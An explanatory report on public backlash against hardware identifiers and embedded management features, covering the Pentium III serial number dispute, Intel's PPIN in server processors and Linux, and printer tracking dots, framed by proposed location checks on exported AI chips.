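# Public backlash against hardware identifiers and embedded management features

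## What these features are, and what counts as a backlash

Manufacturers build chips and devices with functions that work beneath the software an owner installs. Some are hardware identifiers, which are numbers or keys fixed in a chip or device that distinguish it from every other unit. Others are small separate computers for remote maintenance, signed reports about the software a machine is running, or commands that remotely disable a device. Makers add these functions for ordinary reasons, such as tracing stolen goods, repairing office computers remotely and keeping malicious code out of the start-up process. Since the early 1990s, privacy groups, customers and foreign governments have objected that the same functions let someone other than the owner watch or control the machine. Makers backed down in some of these disputes, including the one over the serial number in Intel's Pentium III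 processor, but not in others.

The subject matters now because the US Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. To prevent smuggling, the Chip Security Act would make companies track where those chips are (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills that committee members want in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. None of the measures is law yet, and the head of an advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of them pass at up to 65% (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal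 has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

### The layers of a computer

The lowest layer of a computer is its hardware, which includes the main processor, the memory and other chips. Firmware, the next layer up, is a type of software that gives low-level control of the hardware. It is stored in the hardware's own memory and stays there when the power goes off, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology explains in *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018). The operating system, such as Windows or Linux, runs on top of the firmware and shares out memory, storage and network access among programs. Applications such as web browsers run on top of the operating system.

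A single machine contains tens or even hundreds of small controllers with their own programmable firmware, depending on the system, according to *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft that NIST issued for public comment. The network card, disk and graphics processor each have one, as do some power supplies and fans. Most AI chips are graphics processors or closely related to them, so they also carry their own firmware.

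The lower layers of a computer get much of their power from starting early, because code that runs early can choose what runs next or change it as it loads. On a laptop, a small controller on the main board typically runs first and holds the main processor in reset until the controller is ready. The main processor then runs its boot firmware, which prepares the other components and loads the first piece of the operating system. Applications start after the operating system.

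Higher layers also depend on lower layers for information about the machine. An application that requests the machine's serial number receives it from the operating system, which relies on the hardware and firmware. If the firmware returns a false value, the application cannot independently detect the error. Some firmware also keeps running after the operating system has started, and a separate controller with its own memory can run code that no program on the main processor can examine.

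How much a controller can access depends on its design. A fan controller operates at a very low level but normally can't reach anyone's documents, whereas a controller connected to main memory and the network may be able to. Regenscheid describes much platform firmware as "highly privileged", and treats it as critical that a management controller's firmware cannot affect the security of the main processor. Owners have to trust engineers to build in that separation.

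Regenscheid notes in passing that an owner can replace the whole operating system without changing the hardware or firmware. Somebody who dislikes a tracking function in Windows can install Linux, but if the function is in the firmware, they usually have to find a setting that the maker chose to provide or buy a different machine.

### Signing keys and roots of trust

Malicious code in firmware is hard to find and remove, so makers restrict what firmware a device will run. They usually do this with digital signatures, which rely on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The maker keeps one key secret and puts the other, which can be public, in the chip. To release an update, the maker computes a short fingerprint of the code (a hash) and signs it with the secret key. The chip computes the fingerprint of the code it receives and checks the signature against it using the public key. If someone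 has altered even one character of the code, the fingerprints differ and the chip does not run it.

A computer can repeat this check at every stage of starting up, a process engineers call secure boot. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* describes a sequence in which a hardware component checks the first piece of firmware, and validation then continues in order through the operating system's loader and core.

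The chain has to begin with a component that nothing else in the machine checks, called the root of trust. NIST's *Roots of Trust* explains that security software is only as trustworthy as all the components beneath it, so designers try to base it on a few highly reliable parts. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and technology, describe a root of trust as a small secure component that measures software and firmware and typically holds long-term secrets. The system can use those secrets to give others evidence of its condition.

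Whoever holds the signing key therefore controls what the device can run, and that is rarely the person who bought it. Regenscheid recommends that firmware load only from an authorised source, typically the manufacturer of the system or of the component. This rule blocks criminals, but it also blocks owners who want to remove a function or install their own version, and many of the disputes arise from this double effect. A signature shows who approved the code, not whether it is harmless, so a thief who steals the key, or a government that compels the maker to use it, can produce hostile firmware that passes every check.

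### Five functions that recur

The first function is to identify a device. Every mobile phone has a number, the IMEI, that the network can read when the phone connects. Some identifiers are easier to change than others. The address of a network card, for instance, may be stored in memory that software can rewrite, as Regenscheid notes. Some are also harder to fake. Anyone who has read a plain number can copy it, but a chip can prove its identity without revealing its secret key. An outsider sends a random value, the chip signs it with the key, and the signature shows that this particular chip replied. The privacy objection to identifiers is mostly that two companies that read the same number from the same machine can combine their records about the person using it.

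Makers also build in ways to manage a device out of its owner's sight. A management processor, a small separate computer with its own firmware, lets a technician in one city restart a computer in another even when its operating system has crashed. Regenscheid observes that most modern servers and personal computers include one, although basic computing does not always strictly require it. In an office, the employer both owns and manages the computers, but a home buyer with no technician may well get the same processor.

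Attestation is a signed statement from a device about its identity or the software it runs, which an outsider can check. Many people have encountered it when a banking app stopped working after they modified their phone's operating system. As the device starts, it records a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it. A security component such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores the record and signs it on request, together with a fresh random value from the outsider, so that nobody can replay an old answer. Secure boot uses similar mathematics but stops unapproved code from running, whereas attestation lets the device run the code and report it to a third party, which can then deny service.

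Remote disabling means making a device unusable by sending it a command from elsewhere. Some car lenders install a unit that stops the engine from starting when the borrower misses payments. Critics and journalists often call any such function a "kill switch", but the line between products with and without one is less clear than the phrase suggests. Regenscheid warns that a successful attack on firmware could leave a system inoperable, perhaps permanently. Anyone who can sign firmware and deliver it over a network could therefore disable the device, even if the maker never designed a command to do so.

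The last of the five is to locate a device, as when an owner looks up a lost phone on a map. Phones use satellite signals, which work poorly inside a building full of servers. For exported chips, the alternatives are inspection, company records, and timing a chip's replies to a server at a known place. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip can be at most 150 × t km from the server. A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km. Network congestion can slow the reply and make the chip look farther away than it is.

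These functions depend on one another. A timed reply is of little use unless a key in the chip shows which chip answered, and a command to disable one stolen machine needs an identifier for that machine. People who protest against an identifier are therefore often protesting against what somebody might later build on it. Legislators know about this concern. In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a House version of the chip-tracking proposal, Huizenga (2026) adds that nothing in the section directs the government to require a kill switch.

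### Four questions that disputes blur

Arguments over a feature often go wrong because the two sides address different questions. A maker may insist that a function is off when the machine ships, while critics are asking who could turn it on.

These features differ in who can read or use them. Anyone who picks up a laptop can read the serial number on a sticker underneath, but the same number reveals far more if every website can read it. Other designs fall between these two, limiting access to the operating system, the manufacturer or an official with a warrant. A technical limit of this kind is more reliable than a promise about use, because new management or a new law can change the promise.

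These features also differ in who can turn them off: the owner, an employer's administrator, only the maker, or nobody. If the switch is a software setting, other software may be able to reverse it, whereas a physical fuse inside the chip burns once and cannot be reset. "Off" can also mean different things. For example, a management processor may stop accepting commands from the network but keep running.

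These features also differ in whether they are on by default. An opt-in feature is off until the owner turns it on, and an opt-out feature is on until the owner turns it off. Both give the owner the same formal choice, but the default largely determines how many machines have the feature active, because most people leave settings as they find them and few look for a setting they have never heard of. A shop that hopes to recognise customers by a number in their processors gains little if nearly all of those processors have the feature turned off, so makers have a commercial reason to prefer opt-out.

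The last question is whether the owner can inspect the feature. For full inspection, the maker must publish the source code, and the owner must be able to confirm that the code in the chip matches it. Much firmware ships only as machine code, and some of it is encrypted. Without inspection, an owner has to accept the maker's account of access, off switches and defaults, or wait for independent researchers to take the product apart. Publishing firmware does not guarantee that owners control it, because a maker can still build chips that run only the versions it has signed. Owners can then read the code but not run a modified version.

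The word "backdoor" tends to obscure these distinctions. Strictly, it means a way into a system that bypasses the normal protections and that the owner does not control. Critics sometimes also apply it to functions that the maker documents openly. They may have a fair point about control, but evidence of a documented function that the owner can turn off is not evidence of a secret entrance.

### Who objects, and with what leverage

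To compare cases, this report defines a backlash as public and sustained objection to a feature's existence or terms, with a demand that somebody change it. Boycotts, petitions, complaints to regulators, bills against the feature and purchasing bans all qualify. A report of a security flaw does not qualify by itself, since a patch can settle it, but it often starts a backlash by showing people a component they did not know they had. Silence is poor evidence of consent because people cannot protest against a function they have never heard of.

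An individual user buys one machine, cannot negotiate its design and may learn of a feature only after paying. Users get leverage from publicity and organisations that can act for them, such as privacy groups and consumer regulators. This leverage works best against a company that has a well-known brand and a competitor whose product lacks the feature.

Business buyers order thousands of machines and can write conditions into a contract, so a maker may quietly offer them a version with a function switched off and leave the consumer product unchanged. But makers often build these functions for businesses. A company with ten thousand laptops wants to manage them remotely, even if its employees may not want that. Because the company owns the laptops, a feature that gives "the owner" control gives none to the employees who use them.

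Governments have the most leverage, and they use it both for and against these features. They buy equipment on a large scale, can forbid or require a feature, and can close their market to a foreign product. The power to close a market matters when the maker and the buyer are in countries that distrust each other, because a feature that one government demands may lead the other to stop buying.

### Five outcomes

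Disputes over these features have ended in five ways.

- Withdrawn: the maker stops building the feature into new products, or drops the plan before launch. Units already sold may still contain it.
- Made optional: the feature stays in the product, but the owner can leave it off or turn it off. Opt-in is the larger concession.
- Kept despite protest: the objections are public and sustained, and the maker keeps the feature on essentially the same terms, perhaps with better documentation.
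- Accepted: most buyers use the feature or tolerate it, and organised opposition either never formed or faded away.
- Adopted by law: a legislature requires the feature, which takes the decision away from both maker and buyer.

One feature can have several of these outcomes, at the same time or one after another. A maker may withdraw an identifier from home computers but keep it in servers, or keep a function optional for years until a law requires it. Each outcome describes what happened to a feature under a particular name. The same capability can return later in another component, with different terms and a different reception.

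## The Pentium III serial number, 1999 to 2000

On 20 January 1999 Intel announced that each Pentium III would carry a processor serial number (PSN) that software could read. Five days later the company made the number optional, and by the spring of 2000 it had decided to leave it out of its next processor. Intel denied that this was a victory for a boycott, although it looks like one, and the reasons its staff gave were partly commercial.

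### How the number worked

Intel (1999) described the 96-bit serial number in an application note for programmers. The number had three 32-bit parts. The first was the processor signature, a code for the chip's type, family, model and revision, so all chips of the same revision shared it. The other 64 bits distinguished individual chips and allowed about 18 billion billion combinations. Intel told programmers to display the full number as six groups of four hexadecimal digits. It also told them not to assume that the number was unique by itself, because a processor running outside its specification could misreport it.

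A program read the number with CPUID, an existing instruction for identifying the type of processor. It put a 1 in a register (a small storage slot in the processor) and executed CPUID to get the signature, then did the same with a 3 to get the other 64 bits. CPUID requires no special privileges, so a game or a word processor could run it without permission from the operating system or the user.

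Turning the number off was harder than reading it. Intel's note shows that software did this by setting a single bit in a control register to 1, although Brian Gladman, an adviser to the British group Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties, described a second instruction (Gladman (1999), in *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature*). Nothing could then clear the bit until the processor reset, for example when the user restarted the computer. Until then, CPUID would report that the chip had no serial number feature. Only the operating system, or code with equal privileges, could write to that register, so an ordinary program could read the number but could not stop other programs from reading it.

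This one-way design was meant to keep malicious software from quietly turning the number back on. But every restart made the number readable again until something on the machine turned it off.

Websites could not read the number directly, because a page of text and pictures cannot execute a processor instruction. A site first had to get the visitor to download a program that would run CPUID and send back the result. In the readme file for its control utility, Intel (1999) wrote that a site could "generally not" read the number secretly, since almost all browsers warned users before downloading executable software. Some press reports left out the download step. A news summary in ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999) wrongly reported that the computer would "automatically pump out" its number whenever it went online. But the browser's warning was about downloads in general, so someone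 who accepted a shop's checkout program would not necessarily learn that it read the serial number.

### What Intel wanted it for

Pat Gelsinger, an Intel vice-president, presented the number at a security conference run by the firm RSA. Tom's Hardware's *Latest News from AMD and Intel* reports that Intel described it as the first building block of a wider plan for PC security, to appear in the Pentium III and later processors. A hardware random number generator was due the same year, and further security functions in 2000.

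The main public argument for the serial number concerned online shopping. A customer could tell a shop or bank to accept orders only from a particular computer, so a thief who had stolen the password would still lack the right machine. Companies could also use the number to keep track of their PCs, and help desks to recognise a caller's computer. Intel's application note also listed protecting backups and controlling access to files as uses.

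The patent *Computer system identification* (2010), which Intel filed in February 1999, proposes that chat rooms for minors require a processor number. Moderators could then ban a disruptive user's machine, so that registering under another name would not evade the ban.

Some people who knew the technology well thought the alarm was excessive. Two days after the announcement, Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, pointed out on a cryptography mailing list that many PCs already had serial numbers in their firmware and peripherals, and that a simple routine could combine them into an identifier much like Intel's (Kuhn, 1999). Brand (1999) noted in *Intel Chip ID and Privacy* that Sun Microsystems already put serial numbers in its UltraSparc processors. Still, Intel's number would have made identification much easier, because one instruction would work the same way on every Pentium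 III and the owner could not change the result by replacing a network card.

### How two shops could join their records

Suppose a customer buys books from an online bookshop under her real name and medicine from an online pharmacy under a pseudonym. Each shop puts a cookie, a small identifying file, on her computer. The bookshop's cookie contains the code A17 and the pharmacy's contains Q52. Her browser returns each code only to the site that set it. If the two companies compare their customer databases, the codes do not match, and nothing else connects the pseudonym to her name.

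Now suppose both shops have persuaded her to install a program that reads her processor's number, say 0000-0673-0001-9C4E-72B0-15DA. Both databases now contain that number. A computer can instantly match the two records, linking the medicine order to her name and home address. Deleting her cookies or choosing a new pseudonym will not help, because the number stays the same for as long as she keeps the processor.

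Cookies also allowed some tracking across sites. An advertising network with banners on both sites could set its own cookie and see both visits. But she could delete that cookie, and the network would then have to start a new record of her.

Intel's own engineers saw linking records across companies as one use for a processor number. *Use of a processor identification for authentication*, an Intel patent by Danneels, Nee and Kalbag, describes customer clubs in which a purchase from one company earns free goods from another. Affiliated sites in different internet domains cannot share cookies, which the patent lists as a limitation, but they could share a processor number. Customers in that scheme sign up for the club, but companies could use the same number to link people's records without asking them.

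Intel applied for the *Computer system identification* patent on 26 February 1999, the day the Pentium III went on sale. It describes a processor that can identify a machine to websites without ever revealing its serial number. A website sends a key based on its own web address, and the processor combines the key with the serial number in a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. The site receives only the result, which is the same on every visit, so it can recognise a returning machine. Another site has a different key and gets a different result.

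| What the shops receive | Bookshop's record | Pharmacy's record | Do the records match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cookies | A17 | Q52 | No |
| Plain serial number | 0000-0673-0001-9C4E-72B0-15DA | 0000-0673-0001-9C4E-72B0-15DA | Yes |
| Number scrambled for each site | 1bdf23 | 53gh44 | No |

The scheme needed safeguards against cheating. Two shops that sent the same key would get the same result, so software on the user's computer would check each key against the address of the site that sent it. The order in which two keys were applied also had to affect the result. Otherwise the bookshop could scramble its result again with the pharmacy's key, the pharmacy could do the reverse, and both would get the same value. The user could also choose to see a prompt and refuse the request.

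Some risk would remain even then, because anyone who could guess the range of serial numbers in use could scramble each number in it and look for a match. The protection therefore also depended on the serial numbers being hard to predict.

Intel conceded the privacy groups' main point in a second patent application, filed in March 2000. Mittal and Mi (2005) wrote in *Method and apparatus for hardware platform identification with privacy protection* that a plain identifier "may enable tracking of a user's Internet activity". They proposed that a program already holding a scrambled value could check it against the processor and receive only a yes or no. The Pentium III had no such protection. Its application note describes only the plain number, which was the same for everyone who read it.

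### A number that software could fake

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier objected that the number would not provide the security Intel promised. A website would receive the number through software on the customer's machine, and someone could alter that software to send any number without changing the one in the chip. In *Intel's Processor ID*, Schneier (1999) compared the number to a national identity card that shopkeepers may not inspect, so they have to ask customers for their card numbers and believe the answer.

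Danneels and colleagues had tried to solve this problem by having the server send a small program that reads the number and signs it with a secret key. The key works only once, and the server rejects replies that take longer than, for instance, ten seconds. These limits would slow down a forger, but the secret key still has to be sent to the computer of the person the server is trying to check, where the patent relies on tamper-resistant software to protect it. The Pentium III had no secret key of its own that it could use to sign replies instead.

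The number was also a poor substitute for a password because every site would receive the same one. A dishonest shop that had read it could present it to the customer's bank. Gladman accepted that tying transactions to one PC could add some protection, but doubted it would add much while PCs and their software remained so insecure.

Schneier objected that criminals would fake their numbers while less informed users would lose their privacy, and he compared this to the US government's earlier Clipper encryption chip. The one good use he saw for the number was tracing stolen processors. Thieves were hijacking trucks to get them, and buyers could have checked a processor's number against a list of stolen ones. Intel had said it would not use the number for that.

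### Five days to the first concession

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the consumer privacy firm JunkBusters and the London-based group Privacy International organised a boycott within four hours of Intel's announcement, according to Tech Monitor. On Friday 22 January, Representative Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Intel urging it to reconsider. The groups launched the boycott publicly on Monday 25 January with a parody of the "Intel Inside" logo that read "Big Brother Inside". *Identify the user not the processor* (Bradner, 1999) recalls that the story made the top of the New York Times front page.

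Intel changed its plans that same Monday. It had intended to leave the number on and let users turn it off, but its control utility would now turn the number off unless the user chose otherwise. "We made the decision to change this morning," Intel spokesman Howard High told Computerworld New Zealand, after a meeting with EPIC and JunkBusters the previous week. High said the company did not want people with little technical knowledge to have the number on automatically. CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999) presented the change as an attempt to satisfy privacy groups.

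The groups welcomed the move but kept up the boycott. According to CBS News' *Intel Bows To Privacy Concerns*, David Banisar of EPIC said that a software patch did not resolve the underlying concerns. A two-hour meeting with Intel executives on 28 January did not change the organisers' minds. By early February they wanted Intel to disable the number during manufacture and recall the chips it had already made, and they were threatening to boycott PC makers as well.

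The American Civil Liberties Union and three other groups wrote to Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, on the day of that meeting. Their objection applied "whether the default is on or off". They feared that once most computers had a readable number, websites might come to expect or even require it, and people who kept it off would be shut out. A customer whose bank required the number, for example, would have to turn it on.

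Intel promised not to record which customer had which chip, and said it would not consider offers to build such a list. *Intel Pentium III* (Shimpi, 1999) quotes this assurance from Intel's FAQ. The promise covered Intel's own records, but privacy groups worried mainly about records that other companies would keep.

### What "off" meant in practice

Intel had changed the default in its utility, but the chip still started with the serial number enabled, and the utility ran only after Windows had begun to load. In February, after meeting Intel's representatives, Gladman concluded that any program a user installed could run early in the Windows start-up and read the number before the utility disabled it. Installing software often required a restart anyway, so a program could do this without the user noticing.

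A setting in the BIOS, the firmware that starts a PC, could close this gap by turning the number off before Windows loaded. Intel recommended that PC makers include one but could not force them to. It also advised them to leave the number on by default, so that people who wanted it would not have to look for the setting. Gladman thought that few home users would be able or confident enough to change the setting. He expected the utility to deter only ethical software suppliers, and a BIOS setting to deter software suppliers in general but not determined hackers or intelligence agencies.

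Gladman added that reading the number against an owner's wishes was almost certainly illegal in Britain under the Computer Misuse Act, but that the people most likely to do it were the least likely to respect the law or were often exempt from it. He did not object to a serial number in principle, but he complained that Intel had weighed the risks and benefits on behalf of PC owners without properly consulting them.

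JunkBusters then accused Intel of misleading the public. After a preview of the chip on 17 February, its president, Jason Catlett, said that PC makers had always controlled the default setting, so Intel had promised something it could not deliver. High replied that every PC maker would provide the utility, either installed on the hard disk or on a CD, according to CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999). A utility supplied on a CD would protect only the buyers who used it, and Intel said in its own readme file that the vast majority of Pentium III systems shipped with the number enabled.

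A few days before the launch, the German computer magazine *c't* reported that software could turn the serial number back on without the user's knowledge after Intel's utility had disabled it. The magazine's processor specialist, Andreas Stiller, used the chip's "deep sleep" power-saving mode, which could reset the processor. Intel told Computerworld New Zealand that the utility checked the setting every 15 seconds and would turn the number off again. But a program could read the number between checks, because executing the CPUID instruction takes only a tiny fraction of a second.

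Accounts differ on how far Stiller had taken the attack. An Intel spokesman said the magazine's representative had described it as working in theory but not yet demonstrated. World Socialist Web Site's *Privacy rights threatened by Intel's new computer chip* (1999) reported that he had remotely turned on a computer's serial number. Intel officials had already acknowledged that a skilled hacker could get past the utility.

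### Complaints, a bill and a Chinese notice

The Pentium III went on sale on 26 February with the number still in it. The same day, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and other groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. They alleged that Intel had engaged in unfair and deceptive trade practices by promoting the number as a security feature without mentioning its privacy risks. They wanted the FTC to open an inquiry, halt shipments and require PC makers to disable the number securely. Tech Monitor reported that the agency had indicated it would consider the complaint seriously, but none of the later accounts of Intel's decision attributes it to the FTC.

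Arizona state representative Steve May, a Republican, announced on 27 January that he was preparing a bill to ban the sale and manufacture of processors with serial numbers, according to GayToday's *Threat of Privacy Rights Invasion Under Fire*. His plan would also have stopped state agencies from buying computers with these processors, but it did not delay the Pentium III's launch.

PC makers had more direct control over what customers received. IBM said it would disable the number in the BIOS. Shimpi (1999) reported in May, in *Intel Pentium III 550*, that makers of motherboards, the main circuit boards of PCs, had also moved quickly to offer a BIOS setting that turned it off. Disabling the number in the BIOS was a stronger protection than Intel's utility and did not require a recall.

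In March the dispute spread to chips already in people's computers. The Register's *Unique serial number exists in all 25 micron Intel chips* reported an anonymous Intel chip designer's claim that most of the company's recent processors also had a serial number. Intel admitted part of this. It had put the circuit in the Pentium II to test its manufacturing process and meant to switch it off before shipping, but some chips "slipped through" with it enabled, a spokesman said in The Independent's *Network*. The admission showed that Intel had sold chips with a readable identifier that buyers did not know about, though not that anyone had used the numbers.

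China objected on national security grounds. Its Ministry of Information Industry had told computer manufacturers to disable the number, according to an August 1999 article in the Chinese army's newspaper (Cao (1999), in *The Wolf Has Come*). Government computers with Pentium III chips were to stay off the internet even with the number disabled. Intel gave a less severe account, with High telling Tech Monitor that, as far as he knew, the company could sell Pentium III systems to the Chinese government if the number was disabled. The newspaper article also called for a Chinese operating system, so the serial number was only one of its reasons for relying less on American technology.

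### Why Intel dropped it

McCullagh (2000) first reported the withdrawal on 27 April 2000, in *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette*. The article quoted an anonymous Intel source on the company's next processor, later sold as the Pentium 4. The source said Intel expected too little benefit from a planned group of security functions to justify "the bad rep it would give us". A management committee reportedly made the decision after hearing from marketing, privacy and engineering staff who opposed the functions. Intel left out both the serial number and hardware support for digital certificates, which are signed electronic credentials.

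*So farewell then, Intel PSN* (The Register, 2000) reports that Intel confirmed the withdrawal a week later but gave different reasons. One spokesman said that newer technologies were better suited to security and tracking equipment. Another said that security companies had not adopted the number. Intel denied that pressure from privacy groups had killed it, although a spokesman conceded when pressed that there was "an element of negativity" around serial numbers. Microsoft said that it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had.

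The explanation about newer technologies is weak because, as The Register pointed out, all the technologies an Intel insider listed existed before the serial number. They were digital certificates, smartcards, digital signatures, network card addresses and biometrics. Weak demand is a more convincing explanation, since Microsoft denied using the feature and had no obvious reason to protect Intel's reputation.

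Lost sales are the hardest cause to support. No known figures show how many purchases the boycott prevented. Intel made about 85% of the world's computer processors, according to the Associated Press story *Privacy groups to announce boycott of Intel products*, and planned to spend more than $300 million on advertising the new chip. Buyers could turn to AMD, whose K6-III had no serial number, but AMD had not ruled out adding one. Intel's share price rose slightly on the day the boycott began, which is weak evidence about sales but gives no sign that investors expected serious damage.

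The boycott and the press coverage clearly led Intel to change the default in January 1999. Intel made the change on the day the boycott publicly launched, and its spokesman linked it to the meeting with the organisers. The boycott and coverage probably contributed less directly to the withdrawal. With the new default and the BIOS settings, fewer machines would have a readable number, so developers had less reason to support it. The protest therefore probably caused some of the weak demand that Intel cited. The rest may have come from the problem Schneier described, since a number that software can fake is of little use to a security company even when it is enabled.

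Intel's decision to drop the digital certificates along with the serial number is the best evidence that reputation mattered in its own right. McCullagh reported that banks and finance firms would have liked the certificates, so a lack of interest in the serial number does not explain why Intel dropped them too. Intel might well have done so because it expected another public fight over anything resembling an identifier. This evidence comes from one anonymous source, but it is consistent with the spokesman's reluctant admission about negativity. The source also said the committee weighed small gains against a bad reputation.

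Intel continued to pursue ways of identifying machines after it withdrew the serial number. When it confirmed the withdrawal, it pointed to the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, an industry group it belonged to that was developing other security technology for PCs. It later put unique identifiers into its server processors.

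## Identifiers in server processors, colour printers and iPhones

Intel dropped the Pentium III serial number in 2000, but manufacturers kept putting unique numbers in hardware. Intel put one in its server processors from 2013, and hardly anyone outside the industry noticed. Colour laser printers continued to mark pages with their serial numbers after a privacy group decoded one manufacturer's marks in 2005. Apple first let iPhone apps read a fixed device number, then replaced it with one that the owner can change.

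### The number in server processors

The Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN) is a 64-bit value that Intel sets in the factory. It first appeared in the Xeon E5 v2 server processor, and all cores in a chip package share one number. According to Intel's *Model-Specific Registers (MSRs)*, part of its manual for programmers, the value is unique only among processors of the same family, model and revision.

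Data centre operators use the PPIN to find faulty chips. When a processor detects a hardware error, Linux records it. In *mcelog*, Intel engineer Luck (2016) proposed adding the PPIN to these records so that operators with many multi-processor servers could track which chips were failing. Luck thought Intel could also trace a number back to the factory and production run, which would help if many chips had the same fault. According to Lenovo's *Intel® PPIN*, customers now also need the number for Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme for activating extra functions in a processor they already have.

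Any program could read the Pentium III's serial number, but only the operating system's core, or code with equal privileges, can execute the instruction that reads a PPIN. Two bits in a control register determine whether that read succeeds.

| Enable bit | Lock bit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Hidden, but privileged software can turn it on (the state after a reset) |
| 1 | 0 | Readable by privileged software |
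| 0 | 1 | Hidden until the next reset |
| 1 | 1 | Not possible |

Intel recommends that the boot firmware offer a menu where the owner can opt in. An inventory program then reads the number once and sets the lock, so nothing else can read it until the next restart. Firmware can lock the number as hidden but not as readable. Luck attributed this design to "the huge stink last time", meaning the Pentium III dispute, and said the lock lets people be sure the number stays off.

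The Pentium III's number was readable after every reset, whereas a Xeon's is hidden, so running early doesn't help an ordinary program read it.

### How Linux developers received it

Luck's patch was less cautious than Intel's manual. At start-up Linux checks the control register, and if the firmware has left the number hidden but unlocked, Linux turns it on and leaves it on. Another developer, Henrique de Moraes Holschuh, objected that Intel had made the feature opt-in to protect privacy, and wanted Linux to lock the number at start-up unless an administrator had asked to enable it. Luck answered that people who really cared should find the BIOS option and disable the number there. Holschuh replied that "if we enable it, it is our fault".

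The kernel's maintainers accepted the patch without Holschuh's change, and the 2022 code still contained the same step. The owner of a server whose firmware leaves the number unlocked therefore has to opt out. Lenovo Press' *Enabling PPIN on ThinkSystem Servers* describes a "PPIN Opt-in" setting, but notes that some platforms hide it and enable the number by default. By contrast, developers of coreboot, an open-source replacement for manufacturers' boot firmware, wrote code for Xeon servers that hides the number and locks it.

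AMD's server processors have an equivalent number, and Huang (2020) added Linux support for it in *x86/mce/amd*. The controls are so similar that Linux now handles both companies' numbers with the same code.

*PPIN (Protected Processor Inventory Number) updates* (Luck, 2022) proposed a file that would show the number at any time. Luck argued that hiding an inventory number until something broke was "user hostile". Borislav Petkov, who reviewed the change, asked who would use the file, since removing a visible feature later is always painful. Luck thought that worries about readable serial numbers were out of date because websites had found a dozen other ways to track people. Petkov still wanted to avoid a privacy problem that nobody had considered.

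Luck then suggested that a company that rents out computing might not want customers to work out that it was moving their jobs between machines. The developers restricted the file to the administrator account. Developers of Xen, software that runs several virtual machines on one server, had faced a similar question earlier. A set of patches by Jan (2019), in *x86*, explicitly denied those virtual machines access to the number.

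There is no sign of a boycott, a regulatory complaint or a bill against the PPIN. In 2016 Luck remarked on the lack of outrage after three generations of processors, and asked whether privacy groups no longer read Intel's manuals from cover to cover. Holschuh doubted that they did, and thought only a very careful reader would notice the number. Holschuh also thought a critic would not look very reasonable, because the design protected anyone who had not asked for the feature.

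The type of machine probably explains the lack of protest better than obscurity does. Companies that own servers already keep lists of them, and privacy groups have little reason to campaign against a number that no shop can read from a customer's laptop. Some desktop and laptop processors do contain the PPIN register, but Luck reported that the firmware in finished products leaves it locked and hidden. Obscurity may explain the early silence, but it is a weaker explanation now that server makers publish instructions for reading the number.

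### Yellow dots on printed pages

Many colour laser printers and copiers add a faint pattern of yellow dots to the pages they print. In November 2004 the magazine PC World reported that several makers were encoding serial numbers on every document this way, and that governments, including the US government, used the marks to track counterfeiters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in San Francisco, collected sample pages from the public to decode the dots.

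The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) decoded the tracking dots from Xerox's DocuColor line in October 2005. The team photographed the dots with a $60 children's microscope, solved the pattern about a week after getting the printouts and spent less than $1,000, according to Cheung in *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*. Each dot is less than a millimetre across, according to EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*. The yellow dots are hard to see on white paper but look black under blue light.

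EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, repeated over the whole page. Most columns can hold a binary number. Seven of the rows stand for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the column's value is the sum of the rows that contain a dot. To record the serial number 00654321, the printer splits it into 00, 65, 43 and 21 and gives each pair its own column. The column for 65 has dots in the 64 row and the 1 row.

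The top row is for checking. The printer puts a dot there whenever a column would otherwise have an even number of dots, so the column for 65 gets a third dot. An even count therefore means that the reader has misread the column. The leftmost column checks the rows in the same way, and the two checks together locate a single wrong dot. Other columns record the date and time of printing.

Anyone who can read the code can tell that two pages came from the same printer, but to identify who printed them, an investigator also needs a record linking the serial number to the machine's buyer or user. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, reported that the dots let the US Secret Service enlist manufacturers' help in tracing forged currency. The news report *Advocates crack printer identifier code* (2005) also gave counterfeiting as the reason for the system, and included EFF's warning that the system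 could let the government identify people who print flyers criticising it. The purpose is fairly well established, but the terms on which manufacturers cooperate are much less clear.

Exposure of the dots led to a protest campaign, Seeing Yellow, which described them as an attack on printer users' privacy and right to anonymous speech. But buyers had no safe alternative. *Decoding Identifying Printer Information* (2007), a set of slides, shows that researchers had not yet decoded the serial numbers in Epson and Konica Minolta's patterns, and that Canon's pattern looked chaotic. The presenters wanted to steer people towards printers without yellow dots, but could not promise that those printers had no other tracking code. Opponents of the Pentium III, by contrast, could point to an AMD processor without a serial number.

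The printer makers also had little to gain from dropping the dots. A police agency found them useful, most customers never saw them, and removing them would probably have drawn objections from the agency before it attracted new buyers. This is an inference, since the makers have said little about their reasons.

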